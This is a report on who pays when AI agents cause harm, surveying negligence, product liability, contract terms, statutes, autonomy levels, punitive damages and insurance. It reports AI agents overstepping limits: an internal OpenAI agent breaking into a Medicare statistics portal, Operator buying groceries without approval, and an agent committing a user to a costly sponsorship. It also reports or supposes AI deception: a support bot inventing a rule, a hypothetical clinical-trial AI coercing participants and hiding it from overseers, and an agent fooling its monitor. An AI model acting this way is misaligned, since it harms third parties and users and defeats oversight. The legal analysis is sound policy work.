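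The implant case is unusual, however. Another study by Galasso and Luo, published in 2024, followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020 and found that suing a product's maker does much less lasting damage to innovation. While a company was fighting a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was roughly 40 percent less likely to submit a new product of the same type to the FDA. Its other product lines were unaffected, its patenting didn't slow, and its applications for new products recovered soon after the litigation ended.

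The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were also safer than the earlier ones, with fewer reports of death and injury. This is about the closest the research comes to showing that lawsuits improve products. Part of the improvement may not be due to the lawsuits, because companies get sued over their worst devices and almost anything they make next will look better.

The seven years are a bigger worry for driving software. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since some courts let a plaintiff use the new design as evidence. A robotaxi company that followed this advice might leave a known fault in thousands of cars. But the company must recall defective vehicles even while lawsuits are pending, so it would have to repair the fault anyway.

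## Who pays today when an AI agent causes harm?

The general law of negligence, product liability, agency and contract applies to AI agents as it does to other business tools, and a few recent statutes add to it. This law works best when someone is physically hurt. But an agent is more likely to cause a loss of money, time or privacy than a physical injury, and claims for those losses are much weaker.

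### The Medicare portal breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one such incident from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending at the company's request. It was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

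OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. It sent the message to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later.

Services Australia has the most obvious claim, for the cost of its investigation, which we will suppose was A$300,000. A university whose study stalled while the portal was closed for repairs might also want compensation. Patients have nothing to claim for if the agent never reached their records. Even if it had, the privacy tort that Australia introduced in 2025 covers only intentional or reckless invasions.

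All of these claims would be against OpenAI, which was the agent's developer, deployer and user. Most cases will be harder because three different companies or people will fill those roles.

### What a negligence claim would have to show

Services Australia would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a kind of loss the law compensates. Carelessness looks easiest to prove. The AI scientist Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that preventing such a hack can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. But an agent that researches public spending needs some web access, so a more realistic precaution would be to require human approval before the agent tries to get data that a site doesn't publish.

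OpenAI could answer that nobody would have predicted this break-in. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, thinks that agents make the usual foreseeability test hard to apply, because the developer and the user may both be unable to predict an agent's steps. But courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. Dana McKay, a computing researcher, told Information Age that the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". If that is right, it was foreseeable that one would eventually try to get around a website's security. OpenAI has since notified dozens of third parties about unwanted activity by its models, so this defense will be weaker next time.

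Causation is difficult to prove when an agent relies on several companies' tools. Suppose the travel company in the earlier example, whose booking assistant runs on another firm's model, also uses a third company's search tool. The tool returns the price of the Lisbon flight in the wrong currency, and the assistant buys a $9,000 ticket. The model's developer can blame the search tool, the tool's supplier can blame the travel company for not setting a spending limit, and the travel company can blame the developer because its model missed an obvious error. More than one of them can be legally responsible, but the customer has to show what each did wrong from logs that the companies hold.

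The Medicare case involved no such chain, but OpenAI could point out that the portal already had a security flaw. Services Australia would have had to fix that flaw anyway, so at best it could recover the cost of finding out what the agent had done.

### When the only loss is money

The type of loss is the weakest part of the agency's claim. Negligence law compensates people for injuries and property damage, and for financial losses that follow from them, but generally not for financial loss alone. The usual justification for this limit, called the economic loss rule, is that one careless act can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood.

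The cyclist with the broken collarbone can claim six weeks of lost pay because she was injured, but a freelance designer who lost six weeks of pay because an agent locked her out of her accounts might recover nothing.

Australian courts are somewhat more generous. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), the High Court let potato growers recover lost export sales after a company supplied diseased seed to a neighboring farm, partly because the growers could not have protected themselves. Services Australia's claim would be weaker because it could have secured the portal.

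Someone who relies on careless advice can sometimes recover a purely financial loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because its website chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision helps customers who rely on what an agent tells them, but not strangers whose systems an agent breaks into.

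In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act seems to fit break-ins better. It lets a hacking victim sue for the cost of responding to the hack if that comes to at least $5,000 in a year. But the access must have been intentional, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its agent did. Australian criminal law has a similar problem. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that an agent cannot have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company behind it. The Guardian reported in November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

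### Is an AI system a product?

Product liability would not help Services Australia, because OpenAI had not supplied the agent to anyone. For agents on the market, one dispute is whether software counts as a product. American courts developed product liability for physical goods and have often treated software as a service or as information.

The best-known ruling on AI came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with the company's chatbot for months, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

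Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, had already sued OpenAI, and seven more suits against the company followed in November 2025. OpenAI responded to the Raines in part that Adam had broken its terms of use. No American jury is known to have decided an injury claim of this kind. Bot Mutiny reports that Texas has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and violated consumer-protection and children's online safety laws.

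The Garcia ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its distinction between the app and its ideas should help people harmed by agents. An agent that buys a ticket or enters a database is taking an action, which its developer would find hard to defend as speech. But Garcia's son died, so her case didn't raise the economic loss rule, which usually applies to product claims too. And, as with the cyclist, the experts needed to propose a safer design would cost the customer far more than the $9,000 ticket.

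### Does tort law need new categories?

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that negligence and product liability can handle today's agents with a few adjustments. Developers should usually be responsible, because they choose the training data and safeguards and can spread the cost of safety through their prices. Users should be responsible when they understand the risk and take it anyway, as when a doctor treats a patient based only on a chatbot's analysis of the symptoms. Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), makes the same case against scholars who consider AI too unpredictable for ordinary tort law.

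One of the adjustments is to award damages in proportion to the probability that carelessness caused the harm, as some courts do in medical cases. Suppose a carefully tested agent would make a costly mistake in 2 percent of tasks, but poor testing raises this to 3 percent. The chance that poor testing caused any given mistake is then one in three. Courts normally require a probability above one half, so every victim would lose and the developer would pay nothing for the extra mistakes. Under the proportional rule, someone who lost $60,000 would get $20,000. Over 100,000 tasks, the developer would pay a third of the harm from 3,000 mistakes, which equals the full harm from the 1,000 that better testing would have prevented.

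This would give developers the right incentive, but a court would need to know both error rates, and usually only the developer could measure them. Herbosch acknowledges that developers have far more information and expertise than the people their systems harm.

The other main adjustment would treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for it. This is less convincing, because a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and a developer may have used exactly the data it intended to use. A court would then have to decide how good the data should have been, which is close to asking whether the developer was reasonable.

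Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further than Herbosch, arguing that general law rarely needs new statutes to deal with new technology. He warns that rushed legislation tends to protect large incumbents and become outdated. That is a good warning about some of the bills below, but general law also includes the economic loss rule, under which many people harmed by agents recover nothing.

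Yao proposes three categories based on how the person and the AI system were working together when the harm occurred:

- In pure tool use, the person controls each step, and ordinary product law applies.
- In collaboration, either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it.
- In autonomous drift, the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

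Most of the law behind these new categories is old. One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client chooses the goal but not the methods and generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. The developer or deployer might therefore be responsible for failing to set a spending limit or require confirmation. A user who knowingly authorized the agent to make payments would share the blame.

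For drift, Yao borrows the rule that an employer isn't liable when an employee abandons the job for their own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect. The comparison helps explain why the user wouldn't be liable, but it gives less reason to make the developer pay. Someone harmed during an employee's frolic can still sue the employee, but nobody can sue an AI agent. Liability for design defects is also seldom strict in practice.

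Under Yao's test, the Medicare breach looks like collaboration rather than drift, because the agent was still looking for the medical data OpenAI had asked it to research. The label doesn't matter in that case because OpenAI was both user and developer. It would matter if a small consulting firm had given the same task to a commercial agent. The firm could argue that it asked for research and never approved a break-in, and that the developer should have made the agent ask first.

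Yao would require agents to do that before any step that is irreversible, affects third parties or has serious financial or legal consequences. Developers or deployers would also have to keep tamper-evident logs, and if the logs were missing, a court could presume that they would have counted against the company responsible for keeping them. The logs would help the Lisbon customer more than the three categories would, because she could use them to find out which company's system had failed.

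### How contracts move the cost

American law does not treat a computer program as a legal agent that can owe duties to the person it acts for. But under electronic-transaction statutes in nearly every state, a program can bind that person to a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. If American law had applied in the Davos case, the man might therefore have owed the sponsorship money, unless he could show that the organizers should have known the AI agent lacked authority.

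He might then try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but the terms of service would be a serious obstacle. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms provided the service without warranties and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, less than 1 percent of the $31,000 sponsorship. The terms also required arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions.

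Business customers took on more of the risk. The same terms required an organization to reimburse OpenAI, as far as the law allowed, for claims that other people brought over the organization's use of the service. If the travel company had accepted terms like these and its assistant harmed a stranger who sued the developer, the travel company could end up paying the developer's costs as well as its own. It could try to pass some of its own losses to customers through its booking terms, so each contract would move the cost toward someone less able to fix the model.

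Large customers can negotiate better terms. Several developers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, apparently because customers insisted. They might also accept responsibility for an agent's unauthorized purchases if enough customers demanded it.

These terms don't bind Services Australia, which never agreed to them. A stranger to the contract can still sue the developer, just as the cyclist can sue Mercedes despite its subscription terms. But a stranger's tort claim is weakest when the loss is only financial. A customer with the same loss has a contract, but it limits what they can recover.

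### What legislatures have done

| Measure | Effect on claims | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (revised) | Treats software, including AI, as a product | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have made fault-based claims easier to prove | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| California AB 316 | Bars the defense that AI acted autonomously | In force since January 1, 2026 |
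| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers | Introduced in September 2025; lapses on January 3, 2027 unless enacted |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would shield some developers from liability for catastrophes | Introduced in 2026; not known to have passed |
| White House legislative framework | Would preempt some state AI laws | Proposed in March 2026; not known to have become law |

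The European directive is the most important of these for injured people. It makes the manufacturer of defective software liable without proof of carelessness, and a contract cannot exclude this liability. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A European family in Garcia's position would benefit from all of these rules.

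However, the directive does not cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. If an agent wiped a designer's laptop, she could claim for her family photos but not for files she used only for work. The Lisbon customer could not use the directive to recover the $9,000.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped victims who sue for carelessness. Once a victim had shown fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that it caused what the AI system did. These claims still depend on each country's own law.

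Yao explains that California's AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. It stops a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted on its own, but the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. Since American courts don't treat software as a person who can be held liable, the statute probably changes the outcome of few cases. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't provide compensation to people who are harmed.

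The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products, settling a question that the Garcia court answered for only one app. It would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, and would restrict the contract terms that developers use to limit their liability.

The Illinois bill would do nearly the opposite. As introduced, it would protect the developer of an advanced model from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. To qualify, the developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer could therefore owe damages for smaller disasters but not for the largest ones. OpenAI supported the bill, and Dickinson warns about this kind of influence.

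Congress has also considered overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt those the administration considers unduly burdensome. The White House framework would leave states their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive. But it would also bar states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If criminals used a commercial agent to break into a hospital, the developer would argue that a damages award was such a penalty. That argument would not have helped OpenAI in the Medicare case, since no third party was involved. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill,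 also released in March 2026, would combine preemption of some state laws with a product liability claim much like the one in the AI LEAD Act.

Australia is focusing on disclosure and punishment. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One is to consider a new crime for cases where a company's AI model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties.

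Legislation planned for 2027 would also require companies to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome such a duty and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). A company that reports a breach gives potential plaintiffs evidence, so liability can discourage voluntary reports. The review therefore recommended exploring legal protections for companies that disclose incidents. Depending on their wording, those protections could make it harder for an agency like Services Australia to use a company's own report in a damages claim.

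## Could the driverless-car rules make AI developers bear the risks they create?

Under current law, people who lose money through an AI agent's mistakes often bear the loss themselves. Several scholars and lawmakers want to change this, some by borrowing from the rules for driverless vehicles. British law is the closest model because it already settles when a person stops being responsible for a machine's driving and which company becomes responsible instead. Such rules could make AI developers pay for many ordinary losses, but they work less well for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns.

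### Autonomy levels for agents

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. It developed from a workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, and takes its main idea, that responsibility should follow control, from the British Automated Vehicles Act. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how freely the agent can use outside tools such as a web browser.

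| Level | What the agent does | Who mainly answers for harm | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Narrow tasks with close user oversight | User | No |
| 3 | Broader tasks, with the user still in charge | User, though responsibility begins to shift | No |
| 4 | Acts with less user control | Increasingly the developer's side | Only if built-in checks leave too much risk |
| 5 | Decides and acts with minimal human involvement | Mainly the developer's side | Possibly |

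The developer's side includes the company that trained the model and any company that built it into a product, which means many deployers are on that side. Interface would often hold these companies jointly responsible, because a victim can't easily tell which of them made the mistake. A business that only uses a finished agent, such as a shop that has one reorder its stock, would count as a user.

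In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. This small incident, described in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), works as a test case.

If this had been a Level 3 agent, it would have filled the cart, shown the total and waited for approval. The reporter would bear the loss if he approved the order without looking at the price. If it had been a Level 5 agent that he had told to keep his kitchen stocked, the developer's side would probably owe him a refund, though he might share the blame if he had given it his payment details without setting a budget. Interface wants users to keep some responsibility even at Level 5, because people who never pay for an agent's mistakes may deploy it carelessly.

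A reporter logged OpenAI's Operator agent into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment information. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before taking an irreversible step, but it took one without asking. British law protects the person in a self-driving car until the car has given them enough warning to take over, and the same reasoning would protect a customer who never saw a request for approval. The fairest rule would hold a developer to the level of autonomy it promised and make it pay when its agent exceeds that level.

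Someone would still have to decide each agent's level. In Britain, the transport secretary authorizes each type of self-driving vehicle, but no authority does this for agents. Interface acknowledges that researchers have no settled way to measure an agent's autonomy. An agent may need approval for payments but not for emails, and a user may be able to turn off the approvals.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines its five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the model is. A court would find this version easier to apply because it could check the agent's settings and logs to see what the user had to do.

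Interface hopes that developers would add more controls, such as requiring users to approve payments, to avoid the greater liability at Level 5. The record of driver assistance gives reason to doubt that this would work. Tesla and Mercedes both kept a human responsible on paper, which helped the companies more than the human. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and its user spends three seconds on each request, the user will click "yes" and notice very little. If the agent made a mistake, the developer could produce a log showing that the user had approved every step. Courts would need to ask whether the user had a realistic chance to catch the mistake.

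### One company to answer for the agent

The British Act also requires every authorized vehicle to have one company responsible for how it drives. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends defining a similar entity for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. Stamp (2025), in *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems*, would extend the British model to autonomous systems in general, including weapons.

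Even Dickinson, who thinks existing law can handle most AI harms, accepts that some machine behavior is hard to blame on either the operator or the manufacturer when nobody can find a single flaw. Naming one company as liable in advance would spare the victim that search.

Stamp also argues that companies have a strong motive to meet safety requirements if they can't sell a product without approval. Cruise's case supports this, because losing its permits hurt the company far more than the fines did. Stamp expects approval before sale to reduce regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the agencies that regulate them. That is less certain, because an approval office deals with the same few companies year after year.

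Holding a single company responsible would suit robots, because a manufacturer sells each one as a unit, though *Embodied AI* raises the question of who should be liable once somebody installs a new model on old hardware. Choosing the company is harder for software agents, because several companies can contribute to one mistake, as with the Lisbon ticket. The travel company seems the best choice in that case, because it offered the booking assistant to the public and the customer knows its name.

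But this choice would not necessarily make the developer pay, because the developer's contract terms may leave the cost with the travel company. Britain's rule that the insurer pays first can also leave the developer paying nothing. To make the developer pay, a statute would also have to limit the costs that contracts can shift.

The newsletter Changing Lanes proposes requiring robotaxi companies to accept liability as a condition of their permits. A company could still recover money from its suppliers without involving the victim. According to the newsletter, the Texas DMV could add this condition by rule, without a new statute. Governments can't do the same for AI agents because there is no general permit for deploying them, but a public agency buying an agent could require the seller to accept liability.

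Haykel also considers the opposite bargain, in which developers get immunity from liability in exchange for safeguards such as outside audits and public disclosures. This might prevent some accidents, but the reporter would still have to pay for the eggs. A no-fault compensation scheme, Haykel's other alternative to lawsuits, would refund him regardless of who was to blame. Whether it made developers more careful would depend on who financed it and whether companies with worse records paid more.

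### The bills of fall 2026

Congress has begun to consider liability for AI agents specifically. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the agents' developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The senators argue that liability would give companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Both proposals target cases like the Medicare breach, where the victim has no contract with the developer.

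A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block a model is like a permit requirement in that it applies before anyone is hurt. Overriding state law could hurt victims if it also displaced their injury claims, which mostly arise under state law.

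These bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new legislation that includes company liability.

### A $10 billion company and a $1 trillion disaster

None of these rules can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its system causes $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion divided by 1,000, or $1 billion a year. The company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected payment is $10 billion divided by 1,000, or $10 million a year. The company bears 1 percent of the risk it creates, even if its victims always win in court.

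This is the judgment-proof problem, and it reduces what the company will spend on safety. Suppose a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the chance of the disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it would reduce the company's expected payment by only $5 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Such a company would also have no reason to limit the size of the disaster, because it would lose the same $10 billion if the harm doubled to $2 trillion.

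Richer companies bear more of the risk. A company worth $500 billion would expect to pay $500 million a year, or half the expected harm. But much of an AI company's value consists of hoped-for profits that might disappear after a disaster, so the victims could probably collect much less than the company was worth the day before.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that a race for market share and founders' overconfidence can lead AI companies to take too little care. A founder who is certain that a disaster can't happen won't be deterred by the prospect of damages, however large. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but neither the point about competition nor the one about overconfidence depends on insurance being the solution.

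### Weil's two changes to tort law

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the most detailed proposal for getting around the judgment-proof problem. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) calls for strict liability and a new use of punitive damages.

The first step would be strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI systems to using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbor's hand, its owner pays, however good the fence was. Under negligence, the victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. The victim may be unable to do this if nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system safe, because courts don't count "not building the system" as a precaution. Weil argues that negligence also gives a company little reason to look for new precautions, because courts demand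 only established ones.

Courts could adopt this rule by treating the training and deployment of such systems as abnormally dangerous, but the activity would also have to be uncommon. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, but many people use them, so the outcome could depend on whether the court considers training or use. The doctrine is also limited to physical harm, so it wouldn't help the customer who lost $9,000 on a flight to Lisbon.

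Some disasters would cost more than a company could ever pay, so Weil would have it pay punitive damages earlier, after smaller accidents that suggest a much larger one could have happened.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is $2 billion of expected harm. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The punitive damages far exceed the harm the participants suffered because their purpose is to make the company count the $2 billion when it decides whether to deploy the system.

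### How the awards would add up

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive award.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm the company's conduct was expected to cause.
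- EP measures how much the precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

If halving the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If it would reduce that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.

The $10 billion company above leaves $990 million of its expected harm uncovered each year. Suppose it expects two smaller accidents a year, each doing $10 million of harm. In one, an agent deceives the system that monitors it, and EP is 1. In the other, an agent misreads a price list, and EP is 0.2, so the average EP is 0.6. The victims of the deception would receive $990 million × ½ × (1 ÷ 0.6), or $825 million. The victims of the pricing error would receive $165 million, bringing the total to the uncovered $990 million.

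The $100 million safeguard is now worth buying. It would halve the chance of the disaster, saving the company $500 million a year in expected payments, even if it prevented neither of the smaller accidents.

The last part of the formula also addresses a danger raised in the discussion of Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. If every small accident could lead to a huge award, a company might focus on preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of disaster. Weil agreed that this could happen and said the formula must therefore give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are connected.

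### What a jury would have to estimate

Juries already estimate compensatory damages, but estimating N would be new to them. Weil suggests that specialists examine particular routes to catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the chance that the system is able to follow it and the chance that it would if able.

Suppose one expert puts these chances at 5 percent and 2 percent. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000, so a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion. Another expert agrees about the first number but puts the second at 0.02 percent, which lowers the expected cost to $10 million and should lower the punitive damages by 99 percent. Neither expert could use past disasters to show who is right, whereas a robotaxi company's death rate becomes clear after enough miles.

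Weil replies that every policy for reducing the risk, including a regulator's rules, rests on an estimate of its size. That is true, but a regulator can respond to doubt with a cheap precaution, while a jury has to choose an amount of money. Weil also says that the jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. But under his proposal, the accident may guide experts toward certain routes to harm without changing their estimates of how likely those routes were, because the company must pay for the risk that a reasonable person would have seen when it deployed the system. This limit is fair to the company, but it removes much of the jury's advantage.

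Weil suggests that a jury could estimate CT, the expected compensable harm, mainly from the harm the system actually did, but the two numbers can be far apart. If the clinical-trial accident had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, a company facing a $2 billion award for it would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. Correcting this would take a $20 billion award, which a company worth $10 billion could not pay, so the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if smaller warning accidents are unlikely.

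### Would courts allow awards this large?

Current law doesn't support the proposal, as Weil accepts. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. The $200 million punitive award in *Benavides v. Tesla* was less than five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, and Tesla is challenging it as excessive. Weil's clinical-trial example needs punitive damages of 200 times the compensation. Florida usually caps punitive damages at three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater, so each participant there would receive at most $500,000 instead of $20 million.

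Weil answers that economists justify punitive damages as a deterrent, and that malice is a poor guide to when compensation alone deters too little. He thinks state courts have the power to change the rule but that legislatures are more likely to do it. With a statute, companies would also know about their liability in advance, which matters because the awards are meant to influence decisions made before any accident.

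A legislature could remove the malice requirement and the state caps, but not the constitutional limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. A court might allow a higher ratio if a statute set the formula, but 200 times the compensation would still be hard to justify.

### Would useful products disappear?

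Making a company pay for more harm than it causes discourages useful products, an effect economists call over-deterrence. Under Weil's proposal, the main danger is a mistaken estimate of the risk. If a jury values a $100 million risk at $1 billion, the company will owe ten times what it should and may withdraw a product that should have stayed on sale. It might also keep selling the product but refuse customers whose accidents are expensive, such as hospitals. DuPont and other suppliers similarly stopped selling materials to implant makers.

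Even damages that accurately reflect the harm could drive a good product off the market if the developer can't charge for all the benefits. Suppose an agent produces medical research worth $3 billion a year, but its developer earns only $800 million because anyone can use the published results. The agent also creates $1 billion a year in expected harm. Society gains $2 billion a year overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $200 million, ignoring its other costs, and would shut the agent down.

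Weil replies that the government should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. He adds that a company can often make its product safer instead of withdrawing it. If the developer bought the $100 million safeguard, its expected liability would fall to $500 million and it would make $200 million. This is a good answer when such a safeguard exists, but otherwise the developer would need a subsidy that Congress may never pass to keep the product on the market.

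The history of driverless cars is mildly reassuring, because there is little evidence that fear of lawsuits caused the long-predicted delay. But those companies faced claims for actual crashes, and nobody has tried making a company pay for a disaster that hasn't happened.

### Would large companies benefit?

Interface notes the concern that stricter liability could deter smaller companies, which can't absorb a large award. But unless companies have to show that they can pay, small ones have an advantage. A startup worth $100 million that creates the same 1-in-1,000 risk as the $10 billion company expects to pay only $100,000 a year, compared with $10 million. Its potential victims in effect subsidize it by bearing the rest of the expected loss.

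Weil would therefore require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A small company selling a scheduling agent would need little coverage, while one training a very capable model would need a lot. The requirement would still favor large companies among developers of the most capable models. That seems acceptable if the alternative is to let companies create risks because they are too poor to pay for them, but less so if insurers refuse small developers only because they have no track record.

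### The harms these rules could price

The rules would work best for frequent, recorded losses that the responsible company can afford. If an agent makes the same $31.43 mistake for 10,000 customers, the losses total $314,300, and a developer that has to refund everyone will spend up to that amount to prevent the mistake. Hardly anyone would sue over $31.43, so a statute would have to require automatic refunds or allow class actions.

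Customers also have some power over developers because they can cancel. Haykel recounts that in April 2025 a support chatbot for Cursor, an AI coding assistant, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Many users cancelled, and the company apologized and issued refunds without a court order. People who aren't customers have no subscription to cancel, so liability matters more to them. The A$300,000 that Services Australia might have spent investigating the Medicare breach would be easy to calculate, and OpenAI could easily pay it, but the law gives the agency at best a weak claim.

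These rules could make developers pay for catastrophic risks only when smaller accidents reveal them, and only as accurately as a jury could estimate them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, ordinary damages would leave most of the risk with the public. They could cover most of the harm if it instead comes mainly from mistaken purchases, leaked data and broken software.

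Some harms would remain outside tort law even if every developer had unlimited money. Weil's examples include political disinformation and the pressure that one company's progress puts on its rivals to take less care. No court could trace a later accident at a rival back to that pressure. American courts would also struggle to collect from developers in countries that don't enforce U.S. judgments. Weil would address these problems with direct regulation, public funding for safety research and international agreements.

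## Can AI agents be insured as vehicle fleets are?

Requiring AI developers to carry insurance, as Weil proposes, works only if insurers will sell it to them. Insurers already cover robotaxis, whose crashes resemble one another and mostly happen one at a time. They have begun to cover AI agents, but only for limited sums, partly because a flaw in one popular model could hurt thousands of policyholders on the same day.

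### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer losses. It needs enough similar losses to estimate next year's claims, and they must be largely independent so that they don't all arrive at once. It also needs a unit to charge by, a maximum possible loss small enough for it to pay, and some assurance that cover won't make customers careless. The industry's standard checklist, which the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982, adds conditions such as an affordable premium.

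A robotaxi fleet meets these conditions much better than an agent service does:

| Condition | Robotaxi fleet | AI agent service |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar losses | Yes, mostly injuries and damaged vehicles | Partly; a wrong refund and a deleted database have little in common |
| Largely independent losses | Mostly, though all the cars run the same software | Not when many customers use the same model |
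| A measurable unit | Miles driven | None agreed, since one task may be trivial and the next critical |
| A bounded maximum loss | Yes for a single crash | Hard to set, except by capping the policy |
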